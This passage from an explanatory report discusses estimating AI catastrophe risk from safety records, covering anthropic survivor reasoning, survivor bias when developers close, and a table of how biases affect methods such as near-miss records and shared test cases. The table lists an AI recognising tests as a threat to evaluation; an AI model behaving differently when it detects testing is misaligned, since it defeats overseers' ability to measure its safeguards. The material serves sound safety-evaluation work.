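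The factor of 5.5 applies when P is already known. If P is 50% and people survived, we should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. But finding one eruption in eleven periods doesn't imply that P is 50%. If it were, people would have had only a 0.14% chance of surviving all eleven periods, compared with 39% if P were one in eleven.

Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's history and is safe from its eruptions. The Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption and would clearly be right to use the observed frequency. People on Earth have the same facts, except that they also know they are the ones on Earth, and Thomas argues that this has no bearing on P. That step is disputable because philosophers disagree about what people should infer from the fact that they exist.

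For AI, the dispute makes little practical difference so far. Suppose the risk of a fatal catastrophe is either 10% a year or 0.1% a year. The chance of going two years without one is 81% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. On Thomas's view, these two years favour the lower risk by about 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence, and on the opposing view they favour neither. The dispute doesn't affect evidence from near misses and double failures that people would survive.

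More ordinary survivor selection could still distort AI records if developers close after serious accidents and their records are lost. Suppose ten developers each had 20 near misses, and the barrier failed in 20 of the 200 cases, or 10%. Two had seven of these failures each, suffered serious accidents and closed. Without their records, the data contain only six failures in 160 cases, or 3.8%. To avoid this, whoever pools the data should list the developers at the start and keep the records of any that close.

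### Which methods each problem affects

The table rates how badly each problem can mislead each method. Shared test cases are least vulnerable to hidden failures, because the tester knows the right answers, while near misses in real use are least vulnerable to test recognition. If the two methods give very different estimates for the same pair of safeguards, the developer should find out why before combining the estimates, because discounting either one can't remove a bias.

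| Method | System changes | Double failures go unrecorded | AI recognises tests | Opponent chooses the cases | Only survivors' records remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of component failures | High | High in everyday use, low in scheduled tests | Low, except in drills the AI can detect | High | Medium |
| Near misses | High | High | Low in real use | High | High if the list leaves out accidents |
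| Coded incidents | High | High | Medium, as many incidents happen in tests | Medium, as they give lower bounds | Medium |
| Shared test cases | Medium, as testers can rerun them | Low | High | High for fixed cases, medium with adaptive attackers | Low |
| Expert judgement | Medium, as experts can consider the new system | Medium | Medium | Medium, as experts can consider an opponent | Medium |
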